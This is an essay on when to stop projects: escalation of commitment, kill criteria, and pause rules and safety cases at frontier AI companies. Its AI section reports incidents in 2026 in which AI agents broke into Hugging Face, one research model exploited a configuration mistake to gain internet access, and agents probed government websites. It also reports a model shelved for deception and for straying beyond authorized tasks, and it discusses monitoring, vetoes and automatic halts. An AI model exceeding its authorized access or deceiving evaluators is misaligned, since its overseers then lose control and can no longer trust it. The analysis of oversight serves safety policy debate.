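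Jon Krakauer, a journalist on Hall's team, wrote in *Into Thin Air* that Hall had mentioned turnaround times of both one o'clock and two o'clock but never said which applied. Krakauer also recounts that Hall had enforced a turnaround in 1995, when he sent a client, Doug Hansen, down from just below the summit. Hansen came back the next year, when turning back would have meant disappointing him a second time. Hall broke his rule, Hansen reached the top with him after four o'clock, and both men died. Three of Hall's other clients worked out before noon that they would be late, turned round, and survived.

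Roberto also reports the view that Everest will always kill people, whatever rules climbers follow. More climbers died in 1996 than in any earlier year, but a larger share of those on the mountain died in other years. Without the storm, most of the latecomers would probably have got down safely, and a rule that people can usually break without harm is hard to enforce.

### Why people carry on

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. In a classic 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates to imagine that they managed a company's finances. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. All then saw five more years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had picked a division that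 went on to do badly gave it about $13 million of the new money, while the other groups gave the previously chosen division about $9 million.

The result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation, since participants simply gave more money to the division that was doing better. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, ran it with 400 people and found partial support. These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that their participants gave to the division chosen earlier:

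| Who made the earlier choice | It did well | It did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 11.5 | 8.4 |
| Someone else | 9.0 | 7.0 |

People favoured a division if they had chosen it themselves, but those whose choice had done badly still gave it less than half of the money.

In a 2012 meta-analysis of research on escalation, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already spent more. But the meta-analysis predates these replications, and published studies can exaggerate an effect if researchers don't publish their null results. Taken together, the evidence suggests that people are somewhat too inclined to stick with their own projects. This is a smaller problem than Staw's students appeared to have, but it could still keep a weak project going for an extra year.

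### What makes it easier to stop

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several ways of making people respond to bad news. Three worked best. One was to set minimum targets in advance and change policy if the project missed them. Another was to make a bad outcome less threatening, as X does when it gives people new projects to lead. The third was to judge people on how they made a decision rather than how it turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed 2021 attempt to reproduce the effect of that kind of accountability. The attempt did not test minimum targets.

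Who sets the stopping rule also seems to matter. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested five ways to help senior executives stop a failing new product. Better information did not help much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to a rule of their own. Committing to a rule that someone else had already set worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still. No method completely removed the bias toward continuing.

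This is awkward for teams that write their own kill criteria, as Foghorn's did. But Foghorn's team based its number on the price of gasoline, which it could not change when the project's costs came out too high. A research team can look for a similar benchmark outside its project, such as the performance of a simpler method.

A new decision-maker may be just as attached to the project as the old one. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who preferred a course of action but had not chosen it reinvested about as much as those who had. A colleague who has praised the project for a year is therefore a poor judge of when it should end, even if she never worked on it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records mixed results from a 2022 replication that tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

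### Letting a coin decide

If people generally quit too late, those who get a random push to quit should end up better off. The economist Steven Levitt tested something close to this in *Heads or Tails* (2016). His website let people struggling with a decision toss a virtual coin, and he surveyed them two and six months later. He analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job.

A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. On important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, people whose toss favored a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to report making one. They were also happier six months later than people whose toss favored leaving things alone. People who are truly undecided should do about equally well either way, so Levitt concluded that they may be too cautious about big changes.

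The participants were willing to use a website to help decide matters as serious as their marriage, and many had heard of it through Levitt's own podcast and blog. They returned only about 8,200 six-month surveys, and some may have said they obeyed the coin when they hadn't. The changes they considered also included going back to school and moving house, so the study is about caution in general as much as about quitting. It measured the happiness of the person deciding, whereas a funder cares about what a project achieves. At most, the study suggests that if everyone on a research team has been torn for months about whether to stop, stopping is probably a better choice than it feels.

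### A state and a date

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, popularized the term "kill criteria". In The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #840*, she recommends that a team stop a project if it has not reached a certain state by a certain date. One of her examples is a new PhD in the humanities who wants a permanent academic job. He should look up how long people usually take to get one, mark that date in his calendar, and do something else if he doesn't have one by then. Otherwise each temporary post will feel like progress, and he could spend twenty years in them.

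AI safety research offers plenty of encouragement of this kind. A team can get a workshop paper accepted, renew its grant and receive a friendly email from an AI company without getting any nearer to a method that works. Suppose four people are building a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. Here are two versions of their criterion:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
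|---|---|---|
| State | "The detector isn't looking promising." | On a model it has never seen, the detector catches fewer than 80 percent of 400 lies, flags more than 1 percent of honest answers, or does no better than a second model reading the transcript. |
| Date | "If this goes on too long." | June 30 |
| Who checks | The team | Priya, who works on another project and had no view on this one, runs the test and sends the result to the director. |
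| What happens | "We'll reconsider." | The work stops on July 1, and the team spends two weeks writing up what it learned. |
| Extensions | Not mentioned | One, of at most six weeks, if Priya agrees in writing that a specific fault spoiled the test. |

Using more lies in the test makes the result depend less on chance. A detector that really catches 85 percent of lies would score below 80 percent about 7 percent of the time in a test with 100 lies, but well under 1 percent of the time with 400. The comparison with a second model is the external anchor. With only the 80 percent figure, the team could talk itself into accepting 70 percent in June. The director should approve the criterion before the work starts, because rules that executives wrote for themselves in the 1997 experiment gave them little help.

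Writing the criterion takes an hour or two, and a premortem will already have produced most of the candidates. Measuring the state can take far longer, as Foghorn's cost model did. In this example Priya might need three days, which is less than 1 percent of four people's work over six months.

Urgency can make a team less willing to quit a failing project, even though every month spent on it is a month lost from a better one. People who think they have two years left may feel that it is too late to start anything new, so their current project seems like their only chance. They may also agree to postpone the June 30 test because they have a deadline on July 10. It is safer to book Priya's three days when the project begins and to require the director's signature for any change of date.

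### Two closures in AI safety

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders. These tools split a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers hope will match recognizable concepts. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler method, a linear probe trained directly on the model's activity, did better, particularly on kinds of requests not in the training data.

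This comparison had some of what a kill criterion needs. The team chose a practical task and a simple rival method, so its own approach could clearly lose. But it published no threshold or date beforehand, and it explained what the result meant for its priorities only afterward. An outsider can't tell whether the team would have stopped if its approach had lost by less, or whether it should have run the comparison a year earlier. Work on sparse autoencoders also never stopped completely, and in December 2025 DeepMind released a new set for its Gemma 3 models. Continuing some work may well be sensible, but a team that wants to hold itself to a decision has to say which work will end.

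In March 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, closed the shared offices in Berkeley that it had opened in 2021 for people working on AI safety and related problems. Its staff published a long, frank account of their reasons, which included doubts about whether helping the field grow did any good, given that FTX had collapsed and some of the field's ideas and people had helped AI companies advance. Lightcone wrote these reasons down while it was deciding to close, and it cited no condition for closing from 2021.

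A kill criterion would probably not have helped Lightcone. The obvious criterion for an office is how many useful people work there, and by that measure the offices were doing well. But Lightcone had come to doubt the goal itself, and a team that sets a target in advance can learn only whether it is hitting that target. Kill criteria are also limited to single projects. A condition for stopping one detector project doesn't help a company decide when to stop training its models.

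### Whether people now quit too readily

Lightcone's account belongs to a small tradition of public closures around effective altruism. Some members of the movement think the tradition has gone too far. *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that readers had given 538 points to the Center for Effective Aid Policy's announcement that it was shutting down. The writer had no strong opinion on that closure but worried that people were treating early setbacks as proof of failure. Expertise and relationships take years to build in aid policy or AI safety, and a project with a 20 percent chance of success can be worth continuing if success would be valuable enough.

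Joey Savoie, who co-founded the charity incubator AIM, replied that people still keep weak projects going too long. He compared each project with other uses of its money and staff. If AIM started six charities together, he would expect far more impact from closing the weakest two after two years and moving their people and funding to the strongest two. Closing a third of its charities would be about double AIM's actual rate.

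The anonymous writer accepted this for funders but was less sure about founders. Good jobs at the strongest charities attract excellent applicants anyway, so a founder who moves there may add little. Another reader noted that a charity funded from outside the movement might be right to continue, because its money would not otherwise go to the strongest two.

Readers' points are weak evidence of excessive quitting, because people may applaud a closure because it is rare and embarrassing. Savoie has watched many charities start, but the estimate is still a guess about what would have happened.

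The two positions conflict less if the team has a checkpoint. Suppose a project needs three years and has a 20 percent chance of producing 20 units of value, so its expected value is 4. If the same people would produce 1.5 units a year elsewhere, they would produce 4.5 in that time, and the project isn't worth starting. Now suppose that after one year there is a test that 90 percent of eventual successes would pass, along with 30 percent of eventual failures. The team continues if the project passes and otherwise spends the last two years on the alternative. The expected value rises to about 5.3:

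0.2 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.58 × 3 ≈ 5.3

Here 0.58 is the chance of failing the test, and 3 is what the team would then produce elsewhere. With a kill criterion, the long shot becomes the better choice. The team will abandon one in ten of the projects that would have succeeded. The anonymous writer feared this loss, but in this case it is worth accepting. If only half of the eventual successes passed the test, the expected value would fall to about 4, and the team would do better not to start. In fields where results take years to appear, it is therefore important to find an early sign that successful projects actually show.

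### A date for giving up on urgency

People can also set a date for reconsidering whether a situation is urgent. In 2025 a writer in the AI safety community proposed the start of 2028. He suspected that some of the field's alarm came from emotional distress, which would make the situation feel steadily worse regardless of what was happening. If little had changed by 2028, he suggested, people should stop and ask whether distress was causing their alarm.

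Others objected that the date didn't match what people had predicted. One thought that most people he knew with short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would be no evidence against roughly 80 percent of the forecasts on record. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, by which time the growth in computing power would probably have slowed. Someone else argued that slow progress would show that superintelligence was further off but reveal very little about how dangerous it would be. The proposer conceded that he had not engaged with the forecasts, but he asked what anyone could observe by 2028 that would make them reconsider. If nothing would, people might spend a decade in distress before finding out that they were wrong.

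The date makes the most sense for people with the shortest timelines. Anyone who expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 will have learned something by January 2028, whether or not that happens. For someone who expects it in 2035, the objection still applies, and a later date would be fairer.

The proposal also lacks a clearly defined state, because alarmed people will disagree about whether things look fine. A group could define one for itself. For example, it could agree to give up its emergency habits if outside evaluators estimate in January 2028 that AI is speeding up research at the leading companies no more than it was in November 2026. It would then restore the reviews it cancelled, make people take their holidays, and consider projects that need three years. It wouldn't need to abandon its work on AI risk, since the estimate would bear on how much time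 is left, not on how serious the danger is. Someone whose salary doesn't depend on the group's alarm should check the estimate.

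## Rules for pausing at frontier AI companies

A pause rule commits an AI company to stop training or releasing a model under conditions it sets in advance. Unlike a kill criterion, it lets the work resume once the company has dealt with the danger. Leading companies wrote their first pause rules in 2023, when no model came close to triggering them and committing to them didn't slow any work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training over safety concerns for the first time. At the time, it was preparing for a stock-market listing, and its main rival, Anthropic, was at most a few months ahead or behind.

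### What the companies promised

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked that it had one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. The second threshold is important because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the early policies set conditions for halting development and release if a company's safeguards were inadequate. The companies promised only to explore oversight by boards or outsiders, so each still decided for itself whether its conditions for halting had been met.

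Critical is the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. OpenAI committed to pausing development of such a model while it worked out better safeguards. In a 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

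### August: a threshold and an incident

On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model called Astra might be Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI applied the rule cautiously. It paused because it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, whereas a company looking for a reason to continue could have kept testing until it was certain.

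On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a larger pause. For two weeks the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI gave two causes, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two causes were separate, since Astra had no part in the break-in, but they came within weeks of each other, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold alone would have led to the pause.

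The rule partly held. OpenAI stopped a good deal of work and said the cost and delay to its research were great. But some training and evaluation of Astra continued because it met new security requirements, which OpenAI was writing during the same weeks. The company was therefore setting the standard and judging what met it while its researchers waited to go back to work.

OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, 11 days after publicly concluding that Astra might have reached the threshold. As Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* points out, most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, so there were good reasons to update it. But a company that loosened a rule because it had become burdensome would also call the change an update. The two would be easier to tell apart if the company kept the old rule in force until it had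 published the new one and explained each change.

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The release therefore came at most five weeks after the warning about Astra. That may have been long enough to make the model safe to release, but the length of the pause alone doesn't show whether it was.

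### September: another pause and a shelved release

The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI paused because a research model had exploited a configuration mistake and briefly gained limited internet access. It announced the pause days after it began, and hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

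*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, dates the model's internet access to September 2. If that is right, OpenAI took 18 days to stop training, although in August it had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The date may be wrong, or the company may have discovered the access late.

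Being "confident" is also a loose condition for resuming training. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. No outsider had to agree on October 1 that the safeguards were good enough, even though these two organizations had the skill to check and were evidently available.

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal had described more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. Because the model failed a test, this decision was more like applying a threshold than responding to an incident. But outsiders could know how firm the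 standard was only if OpenAI had published the passing score beforehand.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements | A threshold set in advance | Work resumed case by case |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The threshold and the Hugging Face incident | Training resumed, but the largest run stayed on hold |
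| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model reached the internet | Training resumed under tighter security |
| Reported September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

Only the first decision is a clean test of a threshold that the company had published in calmer conditions. The September pause required no threshold, because people find it easier to stop after something has gone wrong than because of a test result. If a company relies on incidents to prompt a pause, the first one may be serious.

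### A safety case before training continues

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines under which a training run stops unless someone shows that it is safe enough to continue. This reverses the usual burden of proof, in which a kill criterion stops a project if someone shows that the project has failed.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where accidents can be disastrous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each generation of models brings new abilities that make the argument harder to complete than in aviation or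 nuclear power.

As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the process has several steps:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone other than the author writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
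3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a fresh security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

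The senior leader responsible for a run is also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. Both count in that leader's performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

The second step gives the critic a reply, which the red teams at US Central Command and in Israel lacked. But only a few senior people have a veto, whereas any first officer can take over the aircraft.

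Letting any one reviewer veto a run stops many more unsafe runs than requiring a majority vote. If three reviewers judge independently and each has an even chance of recognizing an unsafe run, at least one will stop it 88 percent of the time, whereas a majority would do so only half the time. Individual vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of these, about 14 percent will be held up. That may be acceptable when the harm could be irreversible. But these figures hold only if the reviewers judge independently, and three executives who read the same documents and want the same model finished may well make the same mistake, in which case three vetoes are little better than one.

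Automatic suspension helps with a different problem, alerts that go unanswered, because it doesn't depend on anyone being awake or brave enough to act. It would not have helped on June 27, when staff answered the alert but let the test continue. To protect against that kind of mistaken reassurance, OpenAI needs its August rule on alerts that staff can't dismiss.

Including safety in performance reviews could have mixed effects. A manager whose bonus depends on a sound safety case has a reason to take it seriously. But if incidents count against her, she also has a reason not to look for them, much as pilots had a reason not to report their errors to the FAA. OpenAI could reduce that risk by judging managers on how quickly they report and respond to problems rather than how many they have.

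In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a more permanent system that the company intends to use for future models, following the year's two pauses. No new incident or threshold prompted this account. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is usually less time than giving the order will take.

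### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained the clearest promise to stop. It sorted models into levels of danger, an idea borrowed from biosafety laboratories, and matched each level with required safeguards. The policy required the company to pause training only if its models reached a level before the matching safeguards were in place, and the pause would last until they were.

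In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a weaker one. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had "dialed back that language". The new version separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a commitment to delay development, but mainly if Anthropic was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The company argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones continued. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

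The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. By the time it changed its rule, it had enough to lose from stopping that it thought through what its promise would require. In the experiment by Boulding and colleagues, executives also did little better when they had themselves committed to a stopping rule. Rob Hall ignored his own rule on the way to the summit of Everest, whereas Anthropic at least changed its rule openly, before it had to decide whether to stop work on a particular model.

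The condition about leading the race will be hard to apply. A company can't see its rivals' unreleased models, and the leaders are close enough that it could honestly rank itself either first or second. It would also be making that judgment when ranking itself second would let it continue instead of pausing.

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its first training pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which concerns how much AI speeds up the development of further AI. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had seen from current ones. This was an early reading of the threshold, as with OpenAI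 and Astra, and it did not lead to a general halt.

### Six weeks and 14 days

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the safety work was not finished. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the extra time had let the company move people to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Even if most were minor, that is a lot for a company that had thought in August that it didn't need to pause.

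Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

Suppose a company finishes such a model every 90 days. Its researchers can use the newest model for 76 of those days if they must wait 14 days, for 30 if they must wait 60, and not at all if they must wait 90. They can use the previous model while they wait, so a 14-day wait slows them only by as much as the newer model would have sped up their work in that time. Amodei calls the period experimental and may lengthen it. For now, it is probably most useful as a way for the company to learn whether its staff keep to it.

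A waiting period is also easier to check than a safety case. An auditor can look up when training ended and when researchers first used the model, without judging how dangerous it is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a general stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't, "we would stop." As a kill criterion, this has neither a measurable state nor a date, and it depends on the beliefs of people whose company and careers are built on the view that AI can be made safely.

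### Holding back alone

Both companies now call slowing down "pacing". Jasmine Wang coined the term at OpenAI, where she helped lead the work on safety cases, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 394 OpenAI employees and the leading AI companies, made it popular. Companies can agree on pacing more easily than on a pause, because they can support it without deciding how much to slow down or when to start.

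OpenAI argues for a shared standard mainly because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies or how a company would pass.

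Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, while OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would use up about an eighth.

These figures support the argument about long pauses more than short ones. OpenAI paused twice in about two months, shelved a model and still released another in November. Carrying on without pausing also had downsides. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. Altman accepted in September that the shift towards safety would have downsides and considered it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman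 Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Every company can say that it would stop if the others did, and all of them can then continue. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but agreement among competitors is hard to reach. A company that is sincere about stopping could publish the exact conditions under which it would join a pause, such as two named rivals accepting the same limit and the same auditor. Its rivals would then know what their agreement would achieve.

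### Braking near the cliff

Alek Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that safety cases are currently the wrong basis for slowing down, even if every company adopts them. The rule he considers would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, or else halt development until it has answered their concerns. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

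A threshold that leaves enough time to stop can become too high when progress speeds up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 on a hypothetical capability scale, and the company's rule is to stop when a test shows 90. Running the test, debating the result and stopping the work takes two months. If capability grows by 5 percent a month, the company stops at 99, just in time. If AI has doubled the pace to 10 percent a month, the company stops at 109, even though everyone followed the rule. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is therefore a reason to set thresholds lower or shorten the time between a test and a stop.

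Westover's objection would apply even if a test could identify every dangerous release. Even if a company never released a dangerous model, someone could still steal the methods for building it. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to rivals and foreign governments than stopping now at a sacrifice, and if the stop comes as a surprise, there may be too little time to negotiate. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the risk of theft, since they include security and apply to training as well as release, but they do little about credibility or the time needed to negotiate.

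His second main objection is that reviewers would approve dangerous work under pressure. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on debatable judgements. Companies will have strong reasons to continue, and when the judgement is debatable, that pressure will usually prevail. OpenAI's version is more exposed to this problem than the one he describes, because its own executives hold the vetoes.

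Westover would prefer blunter rules as a stopgap. One option is a six-month lag before anyone could use a new model for AI research. At the company that finishes a model every 90 days, this would keep researchers two generations behind. He also suggests limiting the computing power that companies use for such research. He concedes that safety cases could also make companies pause for too long, which might let an adversary build powerful AI first, and his own proposals carry the same risk.

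Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Much of the disagreement is about how well anyone can measure the danger. If tests are reliable, a fixed delay wastes months on harmless models and may be too short for a harmful one. If tests are unreliable, a company at least can't avoid a fixed delay by writing a persuasive safety case. The two approaches can be combined by requiring both a fixed minimum wait after every frontier model and a safety case, so that a weak review would not remove all of the delay.

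### Whether people will actually stop

In 2023, Raymond Arnold, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, raised a more basic doubt about the many plans for building AI safely that rely on a company to notice danger and stop. He argued that this takes the culture of a high-reliability organization, which few organizations have and none can acquire at the last minute. In his view, leaders and top researchers who sincerely care about the risk are necessary but not sufficient. He gave Lightcone as an example, a small team that moved fast and sometimes broke its website. That was reasonable for a website, but he thought Lightcone would have to change a great deal before anyone should trust it to build advanced AI.

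Training people in safety rules doesn't guarantee a culture of following them. One reader of Arnold's argument described a laboratory that handled dangerous viruses, where his wife had worked. Staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam, but they still postponed replacing filters when their protective suits warned them to, and worked through the night to finish experiments. They became more relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far. This is a second-hand story about one laboratory, but it fits the decline in hand-washing over a hospital shift. Arnold also warned that people stop paying attention to rules they consider excessive, so a company that halts model training for every trivial alert may teach its staff to look for ways around the system.

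The events of 2026 resolve part of his doubt. OpenAI paused twice, and hundreds of its employees asked for a slower pace, so the staff were not simply an obstacle to pausing. But pausing during a widely discussed crisis is easier than pausing on an ordinary day in the second year, when the safety case is late and the model seems fine.

Dissent will also be harder if people are afraid, and a dissenting report is of little use if its author is worried about losing her job. Korbak and two colleagues wrote their letter after OpenAI had fired all three of them. They warned that the firings had left former colleagues unsure what they could say and afraid to work with outside safety experts as they had before. The letter gives only their account, and they acknowledged that different versions of the events were circulating.

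A company can test whether it is able to pause by practising. It could halt a frontier training run for one day each quarter, on a date the training team doesn't know in advance, and have an outsider record how long the halt took, who objected and which jobs kept running. Four days a year is about 1 percent of training time. The drill should include a senior person asking for an exemption, since this will almost certainly happen in a real pause.

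## Protected time for exploration, and sabbaticals

Protected time is part of the working week, or a longer leave, set aside for exploring something other than the current project. Unlike a pause rule, it is meant for times when work is going well enough that nobody is looking for anything better. The best evidence for it comes from biologists, and the best-known examples, at 3M and Google, show how easily protected time disappears.

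### Exploring and exploiting

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished between spending an organization's time on exploration (searching, experimenting and taking risks on new possibilities) and on exploitation (refining and using what the organization already knows how to do). An organization that only explores collects half-developed ideas and never becomes good at anything, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method.

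March argued that organizations drift towards exploitation because its returns are surer, come sooner and are easier to trace to the people who did the work. Practice strengthens the drift, since the better a team gets at its usual method, the worse any unfamiliar one looks. Suppose a team could switch to a new method that takes half a year to learn:

| Results per quarter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Year |
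|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| New method | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 44 |

The new method is better over the year, but a director who compares the two in March or June will cancel it. If the team's funding ends in September, she will be right to cancel it, because by then the new method will have produced 28 results and the usual one would have produced 30. This example also assumes that the new method works, and many don't. Urgency makes people judge exploration by its results in the next quarter, when it nearly always looks like a mistake.

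March also simulated an organization of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. The people gradually adopted the organization's official beliefs, and the organization learned from members who were right more often than it was. It ended up knowing more when people adopted the official beliefs slowly, because it could learn only from those who still disagreed. A group in a hurry wants new staff to absorb its view of AI risk in their first week, so it may miss what they could have taught it. But nobody in the simulation could check a fact directly, so this loss is probably smaller for a group that runs experiments than it was in the simulation.

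### Biologists with time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with similar scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder. HHMI funded a person for five years, reviewed the first term leniently, and reduced the money over two years if it didn't renew the appointment. A standard NIH grant paid for a particular project for three to five years, and the money stopped if the scientist failed to renew the grant.

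HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing well, so directly comparing them with other scientists would make its funding look better than it is. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's record to estimate their chance of being appointed and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like plausible appointees, a method called propensity-score weighting. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference in talent.

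The appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by an estimated 39 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. HHMI's scientists also took up newer topics and changed topics more. They had more failures too, publishing about 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Because their total output grew by a similar proportion, failures made up roughly the same share of their papers as they would have otherwise. However, an experiment that fails completely may never become a paper, so this comparison may miss some failures.

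HHMI didn't assign its appointments at random. Its expert panels may have recognized scientists who were about to make a discovery, which a publication record can't show. The appointment also brought money and prestige, which attract good students, so the study can't isolate the effect of patience. Prestige alone could increase citations, but it seems to explain little of the result. In 2014 Pierre Azoulay and two other colleagues found that papers published before an HHMI appointment gained only a few extra citations afterwards, and only for a short time.

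### A lemonade stand

An experiment can separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of talent and prestige. In Ederer and Manso (2013), *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, people spent about an hour running a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and price for the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The school was more profitable, but only for people who also changed the recipe and the price. The experimenters randomly assigned 144 people to three pay schemes:

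| Pay | Choices in the first ten periods that left the business district | People who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods only | 82% | 80% |

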